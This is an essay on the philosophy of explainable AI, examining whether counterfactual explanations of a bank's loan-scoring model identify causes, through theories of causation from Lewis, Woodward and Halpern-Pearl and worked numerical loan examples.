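Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Lewis's measure of similarity between worlds does not keep the past fixed without a special rule, as Lewis had hoped it would. Suppose that Gretta cracks an egg into a pan at 8:00. Lewis wants the most similar world without the cracking to share our past and contain no fried egg. A rival world would share our future from 8:05 on, with the broken shell in the bin and Gretta remembering that she cracked the egg. Lewis thought that each of these traces would need its own miracle, but Elga replied that one is enough. If we follow events backwards from 8:05 and nudge a few molecules, the egg sits in the pan and rots instead of leaping back into its shell. Watched forwards, a rotten egg slowly becomes fresh, which is extremely improbable but breaks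 no law. If that world is as similar to ours as the one Lewis wants, earlier events depend on later ones as much as later events depend on earlier ones.

Tim Maudlin gives a simpler example. If President Kennedy had not been dead in December, he would not have been killed in November, because we do not imagine him coming back to life in between. So the killing and his being dead in December each depend counterfactually on the other, but only the killing is a cause.

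Baron slightly overstates the agreement in reporting a consensus that even the counterfactuals Lewis favoured do not guarantee causation. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, say that many current accounts start from the idea that counterfactual dependence between distinct events is sufficient for causation. But Lewis's particular recipe has few supporters. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, thinks Woodward made a devastating case against it, because it does not explain why anyone should care about causes defined that way.

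The problems about eggs and miracles matter little for a loan model, because someone can just type a different number. Lewis's test has a more ordinary problem here. Suppose the event is that the income entry is 40. The most similar situation without that event is presumably one in which the entry is 39 or 41, and the bank would still refuse. On this reading, her income did not cause the refusal. Lewis could avoid this problem because he also defined dependence between families of alternatives, such as the dependence of a barometer's possible readings on the possible air pressures. Whether the bank refuses or approves does depend on whether the entry is 40 or 46. But choosing alternative values in this way is already close to Woodward's definition.

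### Woodward's definition and Baron's test

Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables. Within that set, X is a direct cause of Y exactly when some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. "Direct" means that the influence does not pass through another variable in the set. An effect can have many direct causes, and there is no limit on the size of the change to X. Woodward also requires an explanation to include a general rule connecting cause and effect, but Baron uses only the definition of a cause.

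To apply it to a model, Baron uses one variable for each feature and one for the output, whose two values are the actual output and the alternative the person asks about. He then tries every possible value of each feature in turn, keeping the others at their actual values, and records the feature as a cause if any value changes the output. All four of the applicant's features count as causes by this test.

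Beckers (2022) points out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that holding a variable fixed is itself an intervention, which is different from leaving it alone. In the applicant's town, where people save a quarter of their income, it would take some effort to raise her pay and keep her savings at exactly 10, though it takes none to do this on the application form. Beckers finds that several definitions of causal explanation that normally differ become indistinguishable if we assume that no feature affects another. He counts this against methods that make the assumption, since he wants explanations to guide people's actions. For causes in the model, however, the assumption is usually true. The exceptions are features that the bank computes from others, such as a ratio of debt to income. Baron advises putting these linked features under a single variable and changing them together.

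Baron asks what a bank could promise its customers about the explanations it gives them. It could promise that whatever the explanations identify as causes really are causes, which he calls basic causal certification. A stronger promise, complete causal certification, is that the explanations always identify *all* the causes. He concludes that standard counterfactual methods qualify for basic but not complete certification.

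### What the closest change leaves out

The applicant's case shows why they do not qualify for the complete one. Suppose the bank measures the distance between an altered application and the real one by scaling income by 10, savings by 5 and debt by 15, and counts a change of postcode group as a distance of 10.

| Change | Distance | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 46 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 50 |
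| Savings from 10 to 16 | 6/5 = 1.2 | 50 |
| Debt from 30 to 0 | 30/15 = 2 | 50 |
| Postcode group from 0 to 1 | 10 | 54 |

The search returns the income change. No mixture of changes gives a shorter distance, because each point of score gained through income adds only 0.1 to the distance, compared with 0.2 through savings and about 0.33 through debt. The bank then reports "6,000 more income". This is true, and income is a cause, but the three features the bank leaves out are causes too.

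Baron argues more generally that whenever two features could each change the output, the proximity constraint excludes the one that needs the larger change from the explanation. A particular list of features may be complete, but nobody can guarantee it. Asking the program for several different explanations makes omissions less likely but does not rule them out, since ten explanations could all be different combinations of changes to income and savings.

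Many methods return only changes that the person could realistically make, which excludes changes of race or age. Baron observes that if such a feature does cause the output, these methods are practically guaranteed to hide it. A dishonest bank could also hide the effect of race by choosing a distance measure that places every change of race farther away than any change of income.

Omission can take a subtler form. If the weight of the postcode in the bank's formula were 4 instead of 10, an address in group 1 would give the applicant a score of 48, so the bank would refuse her at either address. Baron's test, which changes one feature at a time, would no longer find that postcode is a cause. But if she both lived in group 1 and earned 2 more, her score would be 42 + 10 − 6 + 4 = 50, and she would get the loan.

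Baron calls a feature like this *part of a cause*, because it isn't a cause by itself but belongs to a group of features that together are a cause. It could matter a great deal to her, because someone with the same savings and debt in postcode group 1 needs an income of 42, while she needs 46. Her address therefore adds 4,000 to what she must earn. The combined change has a distance of 10.2, so the search will never choose it over a change with a distance of 0.6. A customer who wants to rule out discrimination therefore also needs a list of the parts of causes, which Baron admits is a more demanding requirement.

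### An idle feature in a group

Baron's argument for the basic certificate also relies on groups. If a counterfactual changes only one feature, that feature passes Woodward's test immediately. But Mark Keane and Barry Smyth have found that such counterfactuals are rare, and that many counterfactuals change twenty or more features. Baron therefore lets one variable represent all the features a counterfactual changes. Changing that variable while everything else stays fixed changes the output, so the group is a cause. It follows that every true counterfactual explanation identifies at least one cause, made up of one or more features.

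This test is too easy to pass because we choose the group after seeing which changes worked. No true counterfactual could fail it. Suppose the application form also asks for shoe size, but the formula doesn't use it. If we put income and shoe size under one variable, then change income to 46 and shoe size from 38 to 39, the bank approves the loan, so the pair counts as a cause. Shoe size is not a cause by itself, but it belongs to a group that is, so it fits Baron's definition of part of a cause.

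The same trick works for any feature. A complete list of parts of causes would include race for every refused applicant, whether or not the model used race, so it could not help anyone decide whether to contest a decision. Baron comes close to accepting this in one special case, where no feature can vary independently of the rest. He then puts all the features under a single variable and counts each as a partial cause.

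He cannot intend it in general, though. In his example of a finished list, one feature is a cause by itself, a pair of features is a second cause, and a trio is a third. He ends the list by saying that there are no other causes. Without some restriction on groups, that would be false, because the single feature together with either member of the pair would be another cause. He must be assuming that a group counts as a cause only if every feature in it is needed.

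### The minimality condition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl state such a condition explicitly. They define *actual* causes, which are causes of particular events, such as one man's smoking causing his cancer, as opposed to general truths like "smoking causes cancer". Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the latest version. A group of variables having certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

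1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. With other values for the variables in the group, the outcome would not have occurred, while some set of other variables (possibly none) stays at its actual values.
3. No smaller group taken from this one meets the first two conditions.

The third condition is minimality. Halpern explains that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

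Minimality rules out shoe size as part of any cause. Income and shoe size together are not a cause, because income alone already meets the first two conditions. No other group containing shoe size is a cause either, because whenever changing such a group changes the output, changing the same group without shoe size does too.

Unfortunately, minimality also excludes postcode when its weight is 4. The pair of income and postcode changes the output, but so does income alone, at 46. Savings and debt are each sufficient alone too. Every group that contains postcode and changes the output therefore contains a smaller group that also changes it. Under this definition, postcode, like shoe size, is not even part of a cause.

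This answer is right in one respect. With her actual finances, the bank would have refused the applicant at either address, so her address did not cause *this refusal*. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a rival family of definitions, which count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. These definitions give the same result, because her income, savings and debt suffice for refusal wherever she lives, so her address is not necessary to the set. But her address did raise the income she needed from 42 to 46, and she would have good reason to complain about that.

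The earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, from 2001 and 2005, give a different result. They let the other variables take values they did not actually have, subject to some restrictions. *Causes and Explanations* explains that an effect can depend on its cause "under certain contingencies" even if it does not in the actual situation. If we set income to 42, the bank refuses the applicant in postcode group 0 and approves her in group 1. Postcode therefore counts as a cause in those versions, but shoe size still does not.

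Halpern dropped these contingencies because they had led to a series of counterexamples, and he also cites the new version's lower computational complexity. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation (2021)* compares twelve candidate definitions, one of them equivalent to Halpern's, and recommends a different one. *Actual Causation and Minimality* (2025) argues that either the minimality condition or the usual reason for it needs revision.

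A simple repair for counterfactual explanations is to apply minimality to the *changes* in an explanation instead of to its features. With the weight still at 4, both changes in "income 42 and postcode group 1" are needed, because the bank refuses the loan again if we undo either one. In "income 46 and shoe size 39", we can undo the change of shoe size and the bank still approves. A program can check this by running the model once for each change.

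A closest counterfactual always passes the check if every change adds to the distance. If one of its changes were unnecessary, undoing it would give a closer input that still reached the desired output, so the counterfactual would not have been the closest. The proximity constraint therefore excludes features that didn't need to change, although it also hides causes.

So each feature named in a closest counterfactual individually meets Woodward's definition. If the other features stay at the values they have in the explanation, switching this one back and forth changes the output. This supports Baron's basic certificate better than his own argument does, because it applies to each feature and not just to the group. The guarantee no longer holds if the search gets stuck and returns something other than the closest change, as Wachter and colleagues warned it might. Someone then has to check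 whether switching each feature changes the output.

### Actual values or some values

The last argument followed Woodward's wording, which holds the other variables fixed "at some value". Baron quotes this wording but then explains that holding variables fixed means setting them at their *actual* values. Both readings give the same result for the original loan formula, but they give different results when a decision has two sufficient grounds at once, which philosophers call overdetermination.

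McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a bank's system that rejects an applicant, P, because his employment contract is too short. It would have rejected him even with a longer contract, because it had learned from biased historical data to reject people of his ethnicity. We can treat the system as rejecting anyone who has a short contract or belongs to P's ethnic group.

The system would still refuse P if only his contract were longer or only his ethnicity were different. So if we hold the other feature at its actual value, neither feature is a cause by itself. It would be absurd to stop there, because he was refused for two reasons. If we may instead set the other feature to a different value, each feature is a cause, since contract length determines the decision for someone of another ethnicity, and ethnicity determines it for someone with a long contract. Halpern's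 2015 definition falls between these two results, treating the two features together as an actual cause and each as part of that cause. Minimality does not exclude either feature here, because changing one alone would not have changed the decision.

The readings give these verdicts on the three difficult cases:

| Test | Postcode with weight 4 | P's contract, P's ethnicity | Shoe size |
|---|---|---|---|
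| Change the feature alone, others at actual values | not a cause | neither is a cause | not a cause |
| Smallest group of features, others at actual values | not part of a cause | each is part of a cause | not part of a cause |
| Any group of features, others at actual values | part of a cause | each is part of a cause | part of a cause |
| Change the feature alone, others at some value | cause | each is a cause | not a cause |

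Only the last row separates the features that the model uses from the one that it ignores, but its test shows just that the model uses a feature somewhere. Suppose the bank's model also handles business loans, and uses the number of employees only when the applicant is a company. If we set "company" to yes, the number of employees affects the output, so the test counts it as a cause of every refusal, including that of a private customer who employs nobody.

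This is less surprising given that, as Hall explains, Woodward uses direct causation for relations between variables in general and has a separate notion of actual causation for particular events. Baron knows he is borrowing a general notion, and argues that we can treat "the model yields this output" as a type of event that could happen many times. But a customer's question about her own refusal differs from an auditor's question about whether the model uses ethnicity, and no row of the table is right for both.

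Philosophers have not settled how to treat overdetermination, even outside computing. Lewis thought these cases were unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. Andreas and Günther (2022) count each ground as a cause, without changing any actual values. They remove the information about whether the effect occurred and ask whether the candidate cause would still bring it about. P's short contract passes this test because the system refuses anyone who has one. His ethnicity also passes.

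### When one ground gets there first

McDonnell compares P's case with a slightly different and well-known one, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a window with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the window, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. Suzy broke the window, although it would have broken without her. Philosophers call this preemption, and it was the most damaging counterexample to the idea that effects always depend on their causes.

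Halpern models the story with a variable for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit anything. If we keep that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the window does not break. Her throw was therefore a cause, and by the same test Billy's was not.

Software can have this structure. For example, the bank's program might check the contract first and, if it is too short, refuse the loan without checking ethnicity. In P's case, the ethnicity check never ran. If we hold that fixed and lengthen the contract, P gets the loan, so on Halpern's definition the short contract was an actual cause of the refusal and P's ethnicity was not even part of one. If we leave the two checks out of the description and write down only the rule, the features are joint causes again. Halpern and Pearl call it "a feature of our model, not a bug" that verdicts vary in this way between closely related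 models.

On a respectable theory of causation, a bank could thus truthfully tell P that his short contract caused the refusal. But if P negotiated a longer contract and applied again, the bank would still refuse him. To avoid this problem, McDonnell asks the contrastive question of why the system rejected P *rather than accepting him*. The short contract cannot be the whole answer, because a longer one would not have led to acceptance.

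Counterfactual explanations already have this form. The bank cannot truthfully say "with a longer contract, the system would have accepted you", because the output changes only when the search changes both contract length and ethnicity. The explanation will therefore mention ethnicity, however large the distance measure makes that change. In this case a counterfactual explanation reveals more than a correct statement of the actual cause. If the bank forbids the search to change ethnicity, the search will find no counterfactual, which should raise suspicion.

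Whether a counterfactual explanation can omit causes of a refusal depends on how the grounds for the refusal combine. If each ground is sufficient by itself, the explanation must mention all of them, because any that remained would still lead to refusal. If the refusal needs all of them together, as with the applicant's low income, low savings, debt and address under the original formula, removing any one is enough to reverse it, so the explanation need mention only one and can omit the rest. Real models mix the two kinds of case, and a customer cannot tell from her explanation which kind hers is.

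### A list of causes and a list of advice

Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would give the features that are causes by themselves, then the groups of features that are causes together, and end with a guarantee that no causes are missing. He suggests putting this list in a searchable database, so that a customer could look up race or postcode without reading everything. The second list would contain ordinary counterfactual explanations, chosen because they are close, realistic and useful as advice.

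He separates them because the goals that Wachter and colleagues set for an explanation can conflict. Debt and age may both belong on the list of causes, but a customer often can't follow advice to clear all their debt, and nobody can become six years younger. A single list short enough to act on will tend to leave out what a customer needs for a complaint.

The first list is laborious to compile. A model with 20 features has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty groups of features. Baron's instructions take even more work, because they go through every way of dividing the features among variables, and 20 features can be divided in about 52 trillion ways. This extra work is avoidable, because how we group the remaining features makes no difference when they keep their actual values. One check per group of features is enough.

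But one check may involve running the model many times. If every feature has only two possible values, each group allows only one change, and a computer that runs the model a thousand times a second would finish in about 17 minutes. If every feature has ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ − 1 altered inputs, and testing them all would take around three million years even at a million runs a second. Baron acknowledges that nobody has shown that the computation is feasible, and calls for research on faster methods.

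Minimality would reduce the work, since a program that finds a group sufficient can skip every larger group containing it. The list could still be very long. A model that changed its output whenever at least ten of 20 two-valued features changed would have 184,756 smallest groups. Applying minimality to features would also remove the applicant's postcode when its weight is 4, although Baron wanted the list to reveal that kind of hidden influence. Applying it to changes instead would keep the postcode, but with quantities like income and savings, infinitely many combinations of changes just reach 50. The bank would have to give one example for each group of features and leave out the rest.

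A customer who suspects a specific feature doesn't need most of this. If she thinks her address counted against her, the bank can run the search twice, once for each postcode group, and report the smallest income that would have been enough in each. With a postcode weight of 4, those incomes are 46 and 42. One such difference proves that the model uses her address. Equal incomes would not have proved that it doesn't, because the address might still matter for people with other savings or debts.

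## Whether naming causes is enough without a general rule

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "With 6,000 more income, we would have approved the loan," and income is a cause of the refusal. She still doesn't know how the model gets from an income to a decision. White and d'Avila Garcez think this leaves the refusal largely unexplained. They accept that counterfactual explanations identify some of the causes, but call them "at best, shallow causal explanations". They believe a satisfactory explanation also contains an equation from which the counterfactuals follow. They point out that physicists look for the governing equations and don't settle for a list of counterfactuals.

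### Woodward's definition of explanation

Their standard comes from Woodward, who defines explanation separately from cause. To explain why a variable Y has the value *y*, one needs a generalisation G, which relates changes in some X to changes in Y, and a statement that X actually has the value *x*. X can be one variable or several. Together they explain Y's value if:

1. G and the statements about X and Y are at least approximately true.
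2. According to G, Y has the value *y* when an intervention sets X to *x*.
3. Some intervention that sets X to a different value would change Y, and G correctly gives the new value of Y.

Deducing an event from a general law and the circumstances doesn't always explain it, although under an older theory this was enough. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so we can deduce that he will not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Woodward's third condition excludes this case, because Jones would not become pregnant without the pills either. White and d'Avila Garcez draw the usual lesson that a law doesn't explain an event unless it identifies a cause, but they also object to the bank's letter because it names a cause and gives no general law.

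### Four banks that send the same letter

Imagine a second bank with the same pass mark of 50 but a different formula:

score = 1.5 × income + 0.2 × savings − 0.7 × debt

With her income of 40, savings of 10 and debt of 30, the applicant scores 60 + 2 − 21 = 41, and an income of 46 would bring her to exactly 50. If both banks scale income by 10, savings by 5 and debt by 15 when they measure distance, raising her income to 46 is also the closest change at both, so they send her the same letter. Her neighbour applies with the same income, debt and postcode group but savings of 20. The first bank gives him 54 and approves him, while the second gives him 43 and refuses. Nobody could have predicted this from the letter, because it doesn't include how much savings count relative to income.

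White and d'Avila Garcez also object that a counterfactual alone doesn't show how each cause's influence changes with its value, or whether causes interact. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones at a salary of $32,000 but would have accepted him at $35,000. His salary might have made no difference until it reached $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA.

Two more banks can illustrate this. Both use the first bank's formula with one alteration. The third bank counts any income from 40 up to 46 as 40. The fourth drops the savings term for incomes above 50. Both would send the applicant the same letter again, but the four banks treat other people differently. Everyone in this table has a debt of 30 and lives in postcode group 0:

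| Bank | Income 40, savings 20 | Income 45, savings 11 | Income 52, savings 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (original formula) | approves (54) | approves (50) | approves (56) |
| Second (other weights) | refuses (43) | refuses (48.7) | approves (59) |
| Third (step at 46) | approves (54) | refuses (45) | approves (56) |
| Fourth (no savings term above 50) | approves (54) | approves (50) | refuses (46) |

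The last column should worry the applicant most, because the fourth bank will refuse her again if she gets a bigger pay rise than the letter specified. No sensible person would write such a rule, but a model can learn one in training.

### Why the letter still seems to explain something

*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies Woodward's definition to AI. At the time, Buijsman still called a model's inputs causes. He thinks a counterfactual on its own explains only when it suggests a rule. "If the baseball had been slower, the window would not have broken" makes sense because we know a ball breaks glass above some speed. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window would not have broken" may be just as true, but it is baffling until we learn that a heavier Earth would have pulled the ball to the ground first.

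Small changes can also be baffling. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. With loans, people readily assume the rule that more income is better. That rule holds at the first three banks but not at the fourth, even though all four send the same letter.

Buijsman concludes that a counterfactual alone is not an explanation. I think this is too strict by Woodward's own conditions, which, as Buijsman notes, allow G to contain errors and to cover only one case with a different outcome. For example, G could be "with her other entries unchanged, the bank refuses her at 40 and approves her at 46". This is true and gives both decisions correctly. It is a poor generalisation, but none of the three conditions excludes it. White and d'Avila Garcez reach a stricter verdict because they require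 the equation to include all the direct causes, but the definition they quote doesn't mention this requirement.

Buijsman says that the output of a method called LORE narrowly fails to be an explanation. LORE might report that a model refuses a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and add separately that it would accept an income above 900. Buijsman objects that no single rule covers both cases and that nobody learns what happens between 800 and 900. Joining the two rules with "and" would fix the first fault. The second would remain, but it makes the output a poor explanation rather than no explanation at all.

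### Deeper explanations

Buijsman's account of depth is more useful here than his definition. An explanation is deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different. Accuracy helps, and so does using more abstract variables. If a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card, "because it was red" is a deeper explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers other shades of red.

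An explanation can also be too abstract. If the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it or tickles its chin, then "it pecked because it saw something red, was fed or was tickled" covers more cases but is a worse explanation of this peck. Buijsman therefore also wants explanations to be specific, which means leaving out variables that are irrelevant to the case.

The first bank could send a letter with a deeper explanation: "Your income and savings together came to 50, and with your debt and address you needed 56." This is hardly longer than the original letter, but she could use it to work out that raising both her income and savings by 3 would be enough, and to predict the neighbour's approval. The same letter would be false at the second bank.

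Buijsman also values rules that apply to several models. One classifier recognised tench by the fingers around the fish, because anglers often pose for photos holding it. An irrelevant feature was correlated with the right answer in the training data, and the same explanation can account for a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs. A rule this broad helps developers a great deal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what income she needs.

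### What guarantees an output

Beckers distinguishes counterfactual explanations from *sufficient* ones, which name conditions that guarantee the output. The first bank's refusal depends on all four of the applicant's entries together, so a sufficient explanation must include her postcode, which the letter leaves out. However, such an explanation doesn't identify a change that would get her approved.

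A guarantee can also mislead when features affect one another. In Beckers's example, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and a customer's savings equal her initial deposit plus 30% of her income. With an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000, she has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, she may decide to spend 20,000 of her savings. Her total then falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan. Beckers proposes that the explanation list the variables that must be left alone, in this case her savings.

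Sufficient explanations can be informative when counterfactual ones are not. Another of Beckers's applicants has an income of 250,000, a deposit of 50,000 and therefore savings of 125,000. He would get the loan even with no income, so no counterfactual about his income alone explains the approval. But his income is enough by itself to get him the loan, and an income of 200,000 would not be. He would want to know this before taking a lower-paid job and spending his savings.

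Such an explanation covers every case that meets its conditions but contains no contrast, while a counterfactual explanation provides a contrast but covers only one other case. Woodward's definition requires a rule that covers both outcomes.

### Fitting an equation with CLEAR

White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, built a method called CLEAR to meet Woodward's definition. For a single prediction, it works as follows:

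1. It changes one feature at a time in regular steps, holding the others fixed, until the model's classification flips. It records where this happens.
2. It generates 50,000 artificial inputs and runs the model on each.
3. It keeps about 200 of them that lie between the actual input and the nearest points just across the decision boundary, balanced between the classes.
4. It fits an equation to these points and forces it to pass through the actual prediction. The equation can include squared terms and products of two features.
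5. It uses the equation to estimate where each flip should happen, and reports how far the estimate is from the flip it found in step 1.

White and d'Avila Garcez describe a neural network that estimates the probability that someone earns more than $50,000. For one person the network returned 0.26. When they changed the person's marital status to married, it returned 0.57. CLEAR's equation gave 0.61 for the married case, an error of 0.04.

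Another example concerns a network that gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. With the patient's blood pressure filled in, CLEAR's equation was

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.04 + 1.73\,g - 0.31\,g^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of diabetes and $g$ is the glucose level on a standardised scale. The classification flips at $p = 0.5$, where the left side is zero. Solving for $g$ gives about 0.025, so the patient's glucose would have to fall by 0.512 from its actual level of 0.537. The network itself needed a fall of 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

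Not every equation is this accurate. For a different patient, CLEAR's equation predicted that the diagnosis would change at a glucose level of −0.72, but the network's diagnosis didn't change until −1.08.

White and Garcez counted how often the estimated change was within 0.25 of the real one. Across five datasets, it was that close 39 to 80 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest for credit card defaults, the data most like a bank's. When they added the real flips to the points used for fitting, with extra weight, the range rose to 55 to 99.8 per cent. Part of that gain is automatic, because CLEAR then tests the equation on points that helped to determine it. LIME's equations scored between 12 and 30 per cent, though White and Garcez acknowledge that LIME was not designed for this.

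The usual measures of fit do little to reveal these errors. In one experiment, the equations accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation among the nearby points and classified 98 per cent of cases correctly, yet only 59 per cent of the estimated changes were within the tolerance. White and Garcez call an easily understood explanation with poor fidelity "just misinformation". CLEAR reports its own errors, but it checks only changes to single features, so an equation could pass and still be wrong about how two features combine.

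The third bank's scores show that an equation can fit some points exactly and still be wrong between them. The applicant scores 44 at an income of 40 and 50 at an income of 46. A straight line through those points gives a score of 49 at an income of 45, but the bank's actual score there is 44. The line can be used to answer more questions than the letter, but some of the answers are wrong.

### A complete account that enlightens nobody

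An explanation could avoid omissions by including every cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that every neural network has a "straightforward explanation" of each output, which is a trace of the whole computation. Mechanistic interpretability studies networks through the causal processes inside them, and a trace records every step of that process for a given input. The trace even amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output, but it is usually too long to provide any insight.

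A trace is hard to understand mostly because of its length. The applicant would probably find the trace of her score, 40 + 10 − 6 + 0 = 44, very helpful, but a large network's trace contains billions of such steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress what they explain by using its regularities, though compression isn't sufficient either, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

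A trace also covers only one input, so by itself it doesn't meet Woodward's third condition. A copy of the entire model does, because it covers every counterfactual with perfect accuracy, but it can be as opaque as the original. Buijsman considers the extreme case of a table that lists the output for every possible input. For the first bank, with 100 possible values for each sum of money and two postcode groups, the table would have two million lines. He faults the table for its low level of abstraction and for applying to no other model. I would put more weight on the first fault, because a short rule that applied only to one bank would still serve the applicant very well.

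Woodward's conditions allow both a two-line table and a two-million-line one. The user needs something between the two, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail depends on what a person wants to do with the explanation.

### What single counterfactuals can do

If the applicant asks only why the bank refused her rather than approving her, "your income was 40 rather than 46" answers her directly. Woodward himself treats every causal explanation as such a contrast, and on Baron's account the answer gives her partial understanding. The program finds the answer by running the model itself, so the answer is exact, unlike CLEAR's equations. Even White and d'Avila Garcez suggest that a bank customer may need no more than a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals.

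Several counterfactuals together can reveal a lot about a rule. The first bank could tell her that 6 more income, 6 more savings or 30 less debt would each have been just enough. If she knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can work out that income and savings count equally and that debt counts a fifth as much. This rules out the second bank's formula but not the third's or fourth's, where the same three changes are also just enough. To detect the third bank's step, she would need a combined change, such as 3 more income and 3 more savings, which the first bank accepts and the third refuses.

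The fourth bank's oddity lies beyond the closest change, so a search that stops there misses it. A bank could instead run the model once for every income from 40 to 100 and tell her, "With your other entries unchanged, we would approve any income in that range from 46 up." The fourth bank would have to write "from 46 to 50, or from 56 up". These 61 runs would give her a short rule that covers both the refusal and the approvals, but not the effect of her savings or her address.

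## Causes in the model and correlations in the world

A bank that runs its model once for every income from 40 to 100 can state an accurate rule about incomes, but a critic might reply that the runs revealed only correlations. Baron made this objection in *Philosophers have studied counterfactuals for decades*, an article for a general audience published in The Conversation in January 2023. In his example, Sara applies for a loan and the bank's AI system gives her a low credit score. The bank enters altered versions of her details, finds that the smallest change with a good result is a higher income, and tells her that her income was too low. Baron objects that changing inputs and recording outputs yields only information about correlations, so the bank can say with confidence only that income and credit score are correlated. He concludes that Sara still has no explanation, because explaining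 an event requires knowing its cause.

Baron's paper on causal understanding concludes instead that counterfactual explanations do identify causes of the output, though not reliably all of them. *From What Ifs to Insights* lists causality versus correlation among the differences between counterfactuals in causal research and in explainable AI, yet it also discusses what causes a model's prediction. Whether such statements conflict depends on which two things are supposed to be merely correlated.

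### An experiment on the model

In a bank's model that scores applications, a cause and its effect might be the income entry and the score. An outsider who only collected past applications and their results could easily mistake a correlation for a cause. Even if the model ignored savings, people with high savings would tend to get high scores, because they would tend to have high incomes.

The bank is in a better position than this outsider because it can run an experiment. It sets the income entry to a value it chooses, leaves the other entries alone and runs the model. Nothing else influences both the chosen value and the score. The bank can control this experiment more tightly than any trial with people, because a fixed program returns the same score each time for the same entries.

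*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* uses a small model to show why it matters whether an explanation reflects causes in the model or correlations in the data. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. Shapley values, a popular method, divide this difference among the features by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which they can be introduced. If one infers the missing input from the known one, as an observer of the data would, each feature gets 0.25, although the model ignores the second. If one sets the known input and draws the other independently, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

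The paper concludes that we should treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and that we need no other causal knowledge to calculate how changing them would affect that output. If the objection is about the income entry and the score, it is wrong.

A model trained on past loans learns whatever correlates with repayment in the data. Suppose people in postcode group 1 repaid more often because many of them worked for a stable local employer. The model might then add 10 points for an address in that group. The explanation "With an address in group 1, we would have approved your loan" is true of this model, because the address entry raises the score. But moving there wouldn't make the applicant a safer borrower, since she would keep her present job. She couldn't tell this from the explanation. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*,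 Tešić and Hahn (2022) address the concern that readers confuse causes in the model with causes in the world.

### Sensitivity

The interventionist account counts dependence as causation, so if "sensitivity" just means dependence, counterfactual explanations that show a model's sensitivity to its inputs do show causation. In a more technical sense, sensitivity is how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly, which counterfactual explanations don't report. For example, the third bank's score has a step at an income of 46. The applicant's score doesn't change if she earns 1 more, but it is still true that an income of 46 would have been enough.

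The objection is stronger when it contrasts what would have changed a decision with what produced it. If a system refuses P for both his short contract and his ethnicity, and either is enough for refusal, changing only one would not change the decision, although each is a ground for it. Adversarial images raise a different problem. The altered pixels count as causes under the interventionist test, but a person who learns which pixels they are still understands little about the classifier.

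Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) suggest in *Algorithmic Recourse* that existing methods produce "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual" explanations, because the methods ignore how features affect one another. This distinction seems too strict for statements about the entries on a form, where changing one entry doesn't change the others. But it matters a great deal when someone tries to follow the explanation as advice.

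### What a pay rise would do

Suppose that the savings equation for the applicant's town is now

savings = 0.2 × income + *u*

where *u* is a personal amount that depends on things like inheritance. Karimi and colleagues use a procedure of Pearl's to work out what would happen to her if she earned 45:

1. Infer her personal amount from her present situation. Her savings of 10 equal 0.2 × 40 + *u*, so *u* is 2.
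2. Replace whatever normally determines her income with the value 45.
3. Calculate the rest. Her savings become 9 + 2 = 11, and her score becomes 45 + 11 − 6 = 50.

A pay rise of 5 is therefore enough, although the bank's letter asks for 6.

Their example uses the same lending rule as Beckers's, income plus five times savings, and the same saving rate of 30 per cent. For someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, ordinary counterfactual methods would suggest raising the salary to $100,000 or the savings to $30,000. But raising the salary to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 equals the 225,000 that the lender requires.

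In both cases the change given in the explanation is larger than necessary, but it can also be too small. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that a higher rice paddy would give a better yield. If the temperature drops by a degree for every 100 metres of altitude, moving the paddy uphill may leave the predicted yield no better. Likewise, suppose the applicant can earn more only by moving to a distant town, and has to borrow 1 towards the move for every 1 of extra income, while her savings stay the same. With 6 more income, her debt rises to 36 and her score to 46 + 10 − 7.2 = 48.8, so the bank refuses her again. She would need 7.5 more income instead of 6.

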